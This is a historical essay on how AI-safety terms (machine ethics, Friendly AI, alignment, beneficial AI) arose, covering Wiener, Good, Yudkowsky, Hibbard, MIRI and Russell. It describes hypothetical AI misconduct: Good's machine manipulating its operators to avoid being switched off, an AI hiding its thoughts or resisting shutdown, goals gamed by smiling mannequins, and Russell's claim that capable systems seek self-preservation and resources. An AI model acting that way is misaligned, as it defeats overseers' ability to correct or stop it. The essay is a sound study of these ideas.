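# From Friendly AI to Responsible AI: How the Vocabulary of AI Safety Developed

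## The terms, their users and the ideas they inherited

AI safety is a common name today for research and policy meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Since 2000, people who wanted artificial intelligence to turn out well have also called their aim Friendly AI, Beneficial AI, AI alignment, Responsible AI and Trustworthy AI. An older academic field, machine ethics, was already studying some of the same problems. Each name came from a particular community and carried a view of what the problem is, who must act and what counts as success. A name together with its view is called a framing.

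The table lists the names in order of appearance. Most of the dates up to 2016 come from the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Each date marks a landmark document or period, and the plainer phrases ("AI safety", "responsible AI") were almost certainly used occasionally before then.

| Name | Landmark date | First users | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 1987 | A science journalist, then from 2005 a group of philosophers and computer scientists | The study of how to make machines follow moral rules or reason morally |
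| Friendly AI | 2000–2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | An AI of any level of power whose goals lead it to benefit humans and not harm them |
| AI alignment | 2014 | The same institute, by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell | The problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity intend or value |
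| Beneficial AI | 2015 | Signatories of an open letter to the AI profession | AI whose success people judge by its benefit to them |
| AI safety | 2016 | Machine-learning researchers, in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Research and policy meant to prevent harm from AI |
| Responsible AI | Late 2010s | Companies, professional bodies and researchers | Practices by which the people and organisations that build or use AI answer for its effects |
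| Trustworthy AI | 2019 | An expert group of the European Commission, in its guidelines | AI that meets stated conditions under which people may rely on it |

Some of these communities worried mainly about machines far more capable than those of their own day, and needed words for them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, unlike a program built for one task, such as playing checkers. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system well beyond that level. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition does not specify how such a system would be built.

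An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An industrial accident that kills thousands of people is not an existential disaster, because the survivors can rebuild. People who think AI poses an existential risk therefore tend to rank that risk above other harms from AI, a ranking that doubters tend to resent.

### Three questions for comparing the framings

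In 2006, philosophers of machine ethics raised the case of an automated medical system that refuses a patient a life-saving operation. Observers who all deplore the refusal can still disagree about what went wrong, and so about what to do next. One might blame the machine for weighing the wrong things, another the hospital that bought it and the engineers who tested it, and a third the institutions that gave the patient no way to appeal.

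Three questions help to compare the framings: what harm do their holders fear, who or what do they think needs correcting (the machine, its builders, or institutions), and what would they accept as success? The framings differ largely in their answers to the second question. Critch and Russell (2023) base their taxonomy of large-scale risks in *TASRA* on a version of it, asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. Their categories range from harm with no single accountable creator, to harm from creators who misjudge their product or do not care about its side effects, to harm from criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. They note that most earlier technical papers on such risks had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system.

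### Asimov, Wiener and Good

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which a creation destroys its creator. He later said that his robots "were machines designed by engineers". *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) describes the three laws that he imagined built into their brains as safeguards. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two laws. The laws first appeared in print in March 1942, in the story "Runaround".

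Asimov's answer to the second comparison question is that the machine needs correcting, and engineers do it once, at construction. His own plots show problems with this idea. In "The Evitable Conflict", as the University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* recounts, the machines that run the world economy stretch the First Law beyond its wording to protect humanity as a whole, not just individual people. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot likewise gives itself a "Zeroth Law" that permits harm to individuals for humanity's sake. In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), following the laws as worded also leads to an indefensible outcome. Bullies order a robot to dismantle himself, and Scientific American points out that the laws oblige him to obey and forbid him to defend himself if that means hurting them.

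Fiction gave later writers examples of rules that sound right in English but produce results nobody wanted, though it is not evidence about how real machines behave. In Jack Williamson's bleak *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to "serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise the people who resist.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same point using a checkers program rather than robots. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, and so must stay under their control. The program scored possible moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and from time to time it worked out which weights would have best fitted the record of won games. After 10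 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener then considers the machine's speed. People may eventually be able to understand everything such a machine does, but perhaps not until well after it has finished. An off switch does not solve this, because an operator who lacks timely information does not know when to press it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of national survival, if the game's rules do not match what the country really wants. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had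 better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

That conclusion applies only to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for correction, a condition that quotations tend to omit. It does not depend on superintelligence. Wiener said that machines can outpace people at a task without exceeding their intelligence, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He also placed some of the burden on people, arguing that human understanding has to develop in step with machine performance and that scientists must not assume that faster use of new powers is always better.

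I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied what Wiener had left out. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
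3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The argument depends most on its third step. By definition, the first machine is a better designer than its makers. The definition does not establish how much better each later machine would be or how long each would take, and if every improvement is harder to find than the last, the explosion could die out. Good offered no measurement to settle that, and nobody at the time could have. Burden and colleagues treat the idea with respect but class it with the speculation of its era. They report that the astronomer Martin Rees placed two later enthusiasts for it at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

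Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a compilation on the forum LessWrong, collects passages in which he returned to that condition. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing is to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had worked out why cutting the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He thought people would therefore have to watch its "motivation", as with politicians. He also wanted an association to study the question. In 1982 he wondered whether people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, a plan that depends on the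 machine being docile, which is uncertain.

Wiener and Good both locate the danger in what the machine aims at, but they differ on when the aim becomes critical. For Wiener, this can happen in a bottle factory that runs fast enough, while Good places the decisive moment at the point when machines begin to design their successors.

### Machine ethics

The *Timeline of AI safety* credits Waldrop's 1987 article in *AI Magazine* with introducing the term "machine ethics". Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values explicitly. He proposed "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws. A field formed around the term only in the autumn of 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

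Among its organising figures were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. They wanted a machine that represents ethical principles explicitly, works out the best action from them and can cite them in its defence. A machine that merely behaves well because its designer was careful would fall short. Their simplest illustration was a form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. For each available action the machine computes

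total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over everyone affected and intensity goes from −2 to 2. Suppose an action has an even chance of giving one person three days of pleasure at intensity 2, and is certain to give another person two days of displeasure at −1. The first contributes 3, the second −2, and the action scores 1. The machine does this for every option and takes the highest score.

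The arithmetic is easy, but the Andersons knew the standard objection that maximising a total can mean sacrificing one person for the others and ignores what people deserve. They preferred a theory with several duties, each of which a stronger one may override. They then faced the problem of deciding which duty wins when two conflict again, and tried to have a program learn the answer from cases on which ethicists agree. Medicine looked promising because its goal, the patient's health, is seldom in dispute.

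Computer ethics had dealt with what people do with computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) wanted to study what the machines themselves do. They argued that a complex system needs some capacity to assess its own options, however careful its designers are, because hundreds of engineers contribute to it and perhaps none of them understands how it will respond to new inputs. Their examples are modest: driverless trains, household robots, and a bank's computer that blocked Colin Allen's credit card at a petrol station because he had driven almost 2,000 miles without leaving a trail of purchases.

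They feared software that does harm because nothing in it registers harm. They dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate anyone, and Allen still held that view five years later. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) says he is sceptical of the "Singularity", the supposed threshold beyond which machine intelligence races past human intelligence, and considers even machines that follow moral principles a remote prospect. For this group, success meant building an agent that monitors its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, which a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* calls "functional morality". They did not think they had to settle first whether such an agent is conscious.

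Researchers in machine ethics asked whether a machine can work out for itself what is morally right, a question mostly passed over in work under the later names. One example is whether a robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays its owner's errand. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a robot aligned with a selfish owner would be working correctly if it walked past the stranger. Allen, Wallach and Smit leave the case open and ask whether owners should even have a setting to control such conduct. They also hoped the work would inform moral philosophy, with laboratories testing whether the major moral theories can guide action at all when someone tries to program them.

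They admit the weakness in their approach. Engineers build well when they have a clear specification, but there is no agreed specification of moral behaviour. People who think there never will be one will prefer to ask whose instructions a machine should follow, or who is responsible for what it has done.

### How to date a word

The term "machine ethics" was first used in 1987, and a group adopted it as the name of its own work in 2005. Outsiders arguably never came to use it without explanation. Even within the field, the name had competitors. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, also list machine morality, roboethics and artificial morality. Wallach (2007) explains in a lecture that he liked "Machine Morality" mainly for the alliteration.

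The mathematician John von Neumann used the term "singularity" in the 1950s. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an institute adopted it as part of its name in 2000, and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* brought it to a wide readership in 2005. Vinge notes in his essay that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman intellect, so the word's meaning may have changed considerably since its earliest use.

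Dates that participants give from memory need checking against documents, since an error of even two years can affect who is credited with saying something first. In the 2012 compilation of Good's remarks, lukeprog wrote that discussions before 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, where several of these ideas were discussed early on, were private. A reader, Wei Dai, found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and lukeprog conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Published histories also contain errors. Burden and colleagues say the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2012, while the *Timeline of AI safety* puts the change in its period from 2013 onward.

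Forerunners are harder still to trace, because later readers choose them. Critch and Russell write that Wiener worried about whether the machine's purpose would be "aligned with actual human preferences". This describes his concern fairly, but the word "aligned" does not appear in his article. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good's famous passage but stops before the proviso about docility, the part closest to MIRI's own work. In 2013, Jonah Sinick's post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarked on how strongly Wiener's article overlaps with discussions on LessWrong, which reads more like a discovery than an acknowledgement of influence. Similar worries can also arise independently. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence at some length in a 2004 book, and MIRI judged in 2013 that he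 had apparently come to the subject without the help of Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

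## Friendly AI: a superintelligent machine must have benevolent goals

Friendly AI was the first of these names to be based on the assumption that the machine would surpass its makers. It came from two email lists where futurists discussed the future of technology, Extropians and SL4. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the Extropians list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates SL4 from February 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of about twenty, posted to both, and in July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The same timeline gives the institute's mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but that wording comes from tax forms, which the institute presumably filed later. By early September,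 people on the Extropians list were discussing "friendly AI" without the capital letter.

Yudkowsky did not always think that friendliness had to be built in. In December 1998 he argued on the Extropians list for letting a superintelligent system choose its own morality, and Nick Bostrom replied that a system can be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. According to the Arbital wiki page *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom published a paper in 1999 that singled out the values of a superintelligence as critical, and Yudkowsky has sometimes credited him with inventing the Friendly AI concept. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: AI safeguards*, conceded that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about the subject because he had assumed that morality is objective. On that assumption, a clever enough machine might discover what is right the way it would discover the laws of physics.

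This community had very large hopes. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written around 2000, Yudkowsky sketched a complete path to superhuman intelligence and said he intended to spend his life making it real. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, written in March 2000, he called it a realistic possibility that someone would create a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, before 2015. He imagined it becoming a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer. Killing or injuring someone without their consent would then be as impossible as breaking the conservation of momentum. One list member, in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), asked whether a Sysop that overrode people for their own good was "being friendly", and what it would do about those who rebelled.

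They feared that somebody would build a seed AI without having worked out its goals, and that nobody could correct it afterwards. When another member proposed oversight systems that would shut down a sociopathic machine, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that people cannot put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet". He also rejected the word "control", because a slavemaster controls a person who already has conflicting desires, whereas the builders of an AI decide what desires it has. He denied that anyone does "research" on the matter, since one has to get it right the first time, but nine months later he published about 280 pages on it.

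Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents expected AI to develop much more slowly. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind, pictured a Friendly AI that gained intelligence gradually inside a human economy. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him either that a very rapid rise was more likely or that it made sense to design for one anyway. The writer Damien Broderick suspected that mainstream AI researchers would find the subject premature, like fitting a horse and buggy with a windshield for breaking the sound barrier. In a second message with the same title, Yudkowsky (2000) joked that things would change the day they built a self-improving horse and buggy.

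### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for comment in April 2001 and released the finished version on 15 June (Yudkowsky, 2001). The document applies the term "Friendly AI" to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets no upper limit on how advanced the AI can be, so it covers both a program that manages a city's traffic and a superintelligence.

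A solution therefore has to keep working as the machine becomes more capable. This rules out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such designs might work well at first, but a self-improving machine would eventually outgrow the limit or discover the truth. Yudkowsky would not rely on physical restraint either. He compared his approach to that of a cautious engineer designing a toll bridge, who assumes ten times the expected number of drivers, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, whereas a cautious accountant assumes half the expected number. He therefore assumed that an AI might go from self-improvement to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors.

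He supported this with some arithmetic about stakes. A faulty traffic AI endangers a few million drivers and pedestrians, and a faulty superintelligence endangers everyone. With a world population of about six billion, a 0.1% chance of the second disaster carries an expected loss of

0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000 lives,

roughly as much as the certainty of a traffic disaster. Yudkowsky said he was not a strict utilitarian but thought the comparison made a valid point about which scenario to prepare for. It shows that a small chance can matter, though it gives no reason to think the chance is 0.1% and not a thousandth of that. He in fact considered the rapid scenario the likeliest one, for reasons that rest on his theory of self-improvement.

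In this document, "Friendly" refers to a set of outward behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly. It does not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky says that a machine that always chose the first option in alphabetical order would be entirely acceptable if this somehow produced Friendly behaviour and continued to do so as the machine changed itself. This method would not work because, as far as anyone knows, a mind behaves coherently only by modelling the world and choosing actions that lead towards its goals. Engineers who want Friendly behaviour therefore have to work on the machine's goals.

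Yudkowsky's example of a traffic controller shows why nobody can simply list the right behaviours for an AI. He imagines a planet where the side of the road is a violently political issue. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right, and the Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left. Both parties value human life and want fewer accidents, and they disagree only about which side causes fewer. A perfectly Friendly controller sends cars to whichever side does in fact minimise accidents. The AI has to work out the Friendly act for itself, because the act depends on the evidence even though the value stays fixed. The example is simple because Yudkowsky stipulates that everybody agrees on what matters, and he admitted that he could not think of an interesting real dispute that people had argued entirely in such terms.

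He divided the engineering into content (deciding a case correctly), acquisition (learning how to decide such cases) and structure (wanting to learn). He thought that only wanting to learn was specific to Friendly AI, because any intelligent system must be able to learn. If a machine wants to learn what Friendliness is, the programmers don't have to teach it everything correctly. In one of his examples, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects the word. The AI can learn from such cases that the keystrokes are only evidence of what the programmer meant, and later that what the programmer meant may itself rest on an error of fact or reasoning.

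### Revenge, selfishness and changing one's goals

Much of the document argues against expectations that readers bring from films and from dealing with other people. Yudkowsky asks what happens if somebody punches an AI on the nose. When a human is punched, the blood races and the hands form fists. A young AI has no such built-in response, and might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. For an AI that controls traffic, the nearest thing to a punch would be a hostile visitor removing one of its 512 gigabytes of memory. The program would detect a conflict with its subgoal of having enough memory to model congestion. To reinvent revenge, it would also have to infer that the visitor meant harm, that the harm was aimed at it and not at the city's traffic, and that retaliating changes how people behave in future.

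People regularly told Yudkowsky that a mature AI would see the usefulness of retaliation and install it as an instinct. He replied that humans need ready-made reactions because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second, while an AI running on a processor that performs two billion steps a second can work out each time whether retaliating serves its goals. An instinct would save perhaps a millisecond, and would sometimes trigger retaliation that damaged everything else the AI was trying to achieve, so adding it would work against the AI's own goals. He argued similarly about selfishness. He thought natural selection had added it to human minds because selection acts mainly on individuals, and that an AI built without it would have no selfishness to suppress.

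This removes one motive for harm but leaves plenty of danger. Yudkowsky noted that a traffic AI without wider goals might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, simply because it had no concept of this being bad. The argument also depends on how people build the machine. He conceded that breeding programs by artificial evolution would make Friendliness harder, and said in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, or burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. He plainly found this funny, but it is a more serious possibility for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

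Readers also asked what would stop a self-modifying AI from rewriting its goals. Yudkowsky answered that only the goals themselves should stop it. Gandhi could have decided to become evil, but he cared about people, and becoming evil would have hurt them. A Friendly AI would likewise use its present goals to judge a plan to make itself unfriendly, and would reject it. But by the same reasoning, an AI with bad goals would reject improvements to them. Much of the design therefore concerns an AI that treats its current goals as a fallible description of something outside itself.

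Near the end, Yudkowsky divides the human mind into mechanisms that nearly everyone shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. The AI should ground its morality in only the first two, so that the programmers' own opinions do not influence it. If everyone's preferences could be combined, he argues, selfish wishes would mostly cancel, because each favours a different person, while wishes about fairness would reinforce one another. His example is a boy who claims a whole candy bar and a girl who proposes half each. Splitting the difference would give the boy three-quarters, which is not fair. If 95% of humanity agrees that half each is fair, the other 5% do not change the result.

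He called the argument behind this very tentative, and it is more a general description than a procedure. He is most confident that people would agree on an extreme case: at least 95% would object to an AI that exterminated humanity to solve a mathematical problem. That agreement is enough to distinguish a Friendly AI from a catastrophic one, but it settles very little of what people argue about.

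### Politics, and Hibbard's critique

*Creating Friendly AI* opposes both regulating AI and abandoning its development. Yudkowsky expected legislators to demand features that sound absolute, such as Asimov's laws with no override, because people find absolutes reassuring. He also doubted that anyone could enforce better rules, because an inspector can check whether a program contains a particular feature but not whether its programmers have been honest with themselves about what they are teaching it. A law requiring modular code would have the same weakness, since programmers who did not understand modular code would write code that only looked modular. A review board would help only if it were more competent than at least one of the leading projects, and it would impose its ideas on all the others as well.

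In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, arguing that "we" must give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computing power would keep growing and would bring AI within reach of governments that ignored the ban, then smaller factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He challenged supporters of relinquishment to try it first on nuclear weapons. His own policy was to choose a technology he favored and accelerate it, which was the institute's purpose. He wanted AI to come before advanced nanotechnology because a Friendly AI could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way round.

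Yudkowsky's case against regulation rests on the claim that the most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers, who are also the most likely to get Friendliness right. But the same document argues that more computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier. With enough hardware, less able people could build it first. In the worst case, where brute computing power works as well as intelligent design, he thought humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects but not a hundred. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to hurry, but it is at least as good a reason to want some control over who has the hardware.

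Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disputed the same claim on different grounds. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argues that the values of the most powerful systems will be chosen by their owners, not by researchers. He says these systems will run on five-billion-dollar computers and will value what their owners value, which is profit for companies and political and military power for governments. Even if an idealistic researcher makes a breakthrough, it will end up in the public domain, or a wealthy organisation will buy it, or a state will seize it. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force such owners to protect everyone's interests, through an agency with powers like those that already restrain makers of cars and household chemicals.

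He also complained that the definition of Friendliness was useless when people would need it. An AI must know most of humanity very well before it can separate shared mechanisms from personal opinions, and by then it is already superintelligent. Until then, the programmers decide what "good" and "mistaken" mean, so a wealthy organisation can define them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied on the mailing lists the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and the argument continued for weeks. During the argument, the institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. He came to think that his opponents had contempt for the democratic process.

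Hibbard has turned out to be closer to the truth about ownership, since the leading systems now belong to companies that spend billions on computing. His complaint about the definition is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky did supply an interim rule, under which the AI fulfils people's requests and avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration. But nothing obliged companies to adopt it, and Yudkowsky advised commercial teams to include only the tenth of the Friendliness content that achieves nine-tenths of the effect. He noted that a firm would not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs.

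### Smiling faces and extrapolated wishes

Hibbard proposed building the AI to value human happiness, as trained experts recognise it in faces, voices and body language. On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy this goal (quoted by Hibbard (2003) in *a later message under the same title*). The system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard's reply started from the idea that intelligence is essentially a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

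Each of them had found much the same gap in the other's plan. Nobody could yet say precisely what the machine should aim at. Yudkowsky's next attempt, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. If a man wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B, a helper who knows this serves him better by handing him box B. The AI would extend this correction to all of humanity by estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky hoped that people would have less reason to fight over who wrote the program, because nobody's present opinions would be built in.

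The scheme drops the layers of the 2001 definition but keeps its assumption that people fundamentally agree. Nobody has shown how to compute such an estimate, or how much would remain once the disagreements were removed. Hibbard criticized this version too. Eight years later, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommended theories of ideal preference, which include extrapolated volition, as a promising approach, though not yet a design.

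In 2008 Yudkowsky brought the argument to academic readers in a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He distinguishes philosophical failure, in which the builders choose the wrong target, from technical failure, in which the program does not do what they think it does. His example is a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks happened to come from cloudy days. In a 2012 version of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he admits that the story may be apocryphal. He also asks in the 2008 chapter whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's goal would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

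Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky preferred drama to truth. Reinforcement learning, he argued, only separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them, and does not require a crude neural network. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, quotes Hibbard's main objection that people able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human expressions better than any person can, and that such a system would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

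This reply answers the tank story well, but it is weaker against the worry behind it. A superintelligence would certainly know the difference between a picture and a happy person, but that helps only if its goal refers to the difference. If the goal is whatever an early recogniser scores highly, the machine can know that its makers meant something else and have no reason to care. The early training examples also cannot include molecular smiley faces, because nobody can make them yet. By then Hibbard had changed his design so that people's expressions of agreement would keep training the recogniser, which helps while people are able to object. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* dates the dispute from 2006, but the whole dispute was already present in the mannequin example of 2003.

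The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010), the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, introduced the idea to students. It cites the 2008 chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while expecting that their designs will have flaws and that the system will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig define friendliness as a desire not to harm humans. This definition is easier to teach, but it leaves out the benefit to humans and describes what the machine wants rather than how it behaves.

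Researchers in machine ethics were less impressed. Allen wrote in 2011 that friendly AI would require considerable scientific progress in several areas, and his commentary on the 2012 version of the chapter was more critical. He agreed that one should choose the right target and test the system in the right conditions, but said this was like a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although other people had since proposed specific architectures for well-behaved autonomous systems, and he asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how anyone would get there. Allen thought the route mattered because a superintelligence descended from self-driving cars might bring different risks from one descended from military robots.

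Yudkowsky has a partial defence on his own assumptions, since he wanted a method that would work for any route to superintelligence. But because the method was so general, an engineer with a real system in 2012 could do almost nothing with it. He did not really expect such engineers to use it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says he never had much hope of handing a set of results to some random project about to destroy the world. He thought the builders would need to have worked with serious concern about that danger from the start.

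### Looking for another name

In 2014 MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wanted a better name than "Friendly AI" for the institute's research. He and Bostrom, by then a well-known Oxford philosopher, still used the term that year in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014). People at the institute had been exchanging alternatives since at least 2009, when an email thread produced "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "safely scalable AI". *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2014), a LessWrong post, listed the candidates and his worries about each.

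| Name | In its favour | Muehlhauser's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | The most established term | It suggests the film robot C-3PO and sounds whimsical |
| Safe AGI, AGI safety | Easy to interpret, and governments like to fund safety | Researchers may reply that making such a system safe is impossible |
| High-assurance AGI | Matches the engineering of autopilots and Mars rovers | Nobody will believe in that much assurance |
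| AGI control, superintelligence control | Suggests containment, which sounds feasible | It may remind people of slavery |
| Ethical AGI | None given | It sounds philosophical, seems to assume that moral facts exist, and implies that most of the work lies in choosing goals |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical" | It sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that the old name, "Friendly AI", had become "something of an albatross". He talked to parts of the British government about the risks of AGI, and could not use the term there without seriously undermining his points. He added that nobody had chosen it to win over officials or academics. Other readers found that people mistook it for an AI that is your friend or one that obeys orders.

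Yudkowsky argued against the term "safe". He thought it implied that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason, and that engineers can take an otherwise acceptable AI and add a conscience module. He thought most possible self-improving systems would be indifferent to people, and would destroy them because "you are made of atoms they can use for something else". His remedy was to build a system from scratch with goals very close to an idealised version of one's own.

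He also objected that most of the institute's supporters liked technology and associated "safety" with campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified food. To them, he said, the word means that "you must spend infinite money on infinitesimal risks". He complained that many readers already attributed this reasoning to MIRI, although he had repeatedly rejected it. His 2001 arithmetic about a 0.1% chance helps explain the misreading, even if he had used it only to choose which scenario to design for. He would have preferred a name that did not sound like anything, perhaps from Greek or Latin, or failing that "high-assurance AI".

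Muehlhauser stayed with "AGI safety". He thought putting "safety" after "AGI" answered much of the objection, because "computer security" is a respectable field whose members never promise a perfectly secure computer. He conceded that newcomers might imagine a small set of faults to patch, but thought one could correct that once they were listening. He also thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong people, because MIRI most needed brilliant researchers, who were put off by a "whimsical home-brewed term" and by a tone that struck academics as arrogant. Readers who voted in a poll under the post seem to have agreed with him, but MIRI soon settled on "alignment" instead.

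Some readers still found the older term "Friendly" useful. One pointed out that a hostile machine in a secure container is safe without being Friendly, and that the safest AGI would never do anything beyond the work people already do. Another disliked "safe AGI" because it seemed to include machines that are Unfriendly but too stupid to be dangerous. People who use the term this way call a machine Friendly only if its own goals would lead it to benefit humanity even when nothing could stop it from doing otherwise. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, which a well-behaved automated traffic controller could have met.

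## Beneficial AI: the AI profession must change its aim

In November 2014, while MIRI was looking for a name that would not put off researchers, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author at Berkeley, restated the worry in the ordinary terms of his field. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) treats the fear of machines taking over as a superstition that technical people have borrowed from religion, with superintelligence as the deity. He asks readers to imagine cheap printed drones that fly about killing people. He argues that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them, so society should worry about the drones rather than the algorithm.

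Russell's reply was about a machine's ability to make good decisions, not consciousness or evil intent. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford presented the reply as a description of its own position. "Good" here means scoring well on a utility function, a formula in which the designer gives every outcome a number. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it complete whatever task it has. Russell added that a system on the internet can already reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so it would hardly need Lanier's drones.

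The most technical part of the reply concerns whatever the designer leaves out. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Russell pointed out that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a controller divides 100 units of river water between a factory, which gets x, and a town downstream, which gets y, so that

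x + y = 100.

The controller's objective is the factory's output, which rises with x. The town does not appear in the objective, and every unit it receives reduces output, so the best solution is x = 100 and y = 0. A cruder program that stopped at the first acceptable setting might have left the town 40 units, so with this objective the better optimiser does more damage. Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because optimising need not change a neglected variable that does not compete with the objective for anything.

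AI researchers had been working on better optimisers for decades, and by this argument their success made the problem worse. Russell wanted them to change the field's goal from pure intelligence to "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". He compared this to nuclear fusion research, where containing the reaction is part of the job. He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected, and that the change had to come from AI researchers themselves.

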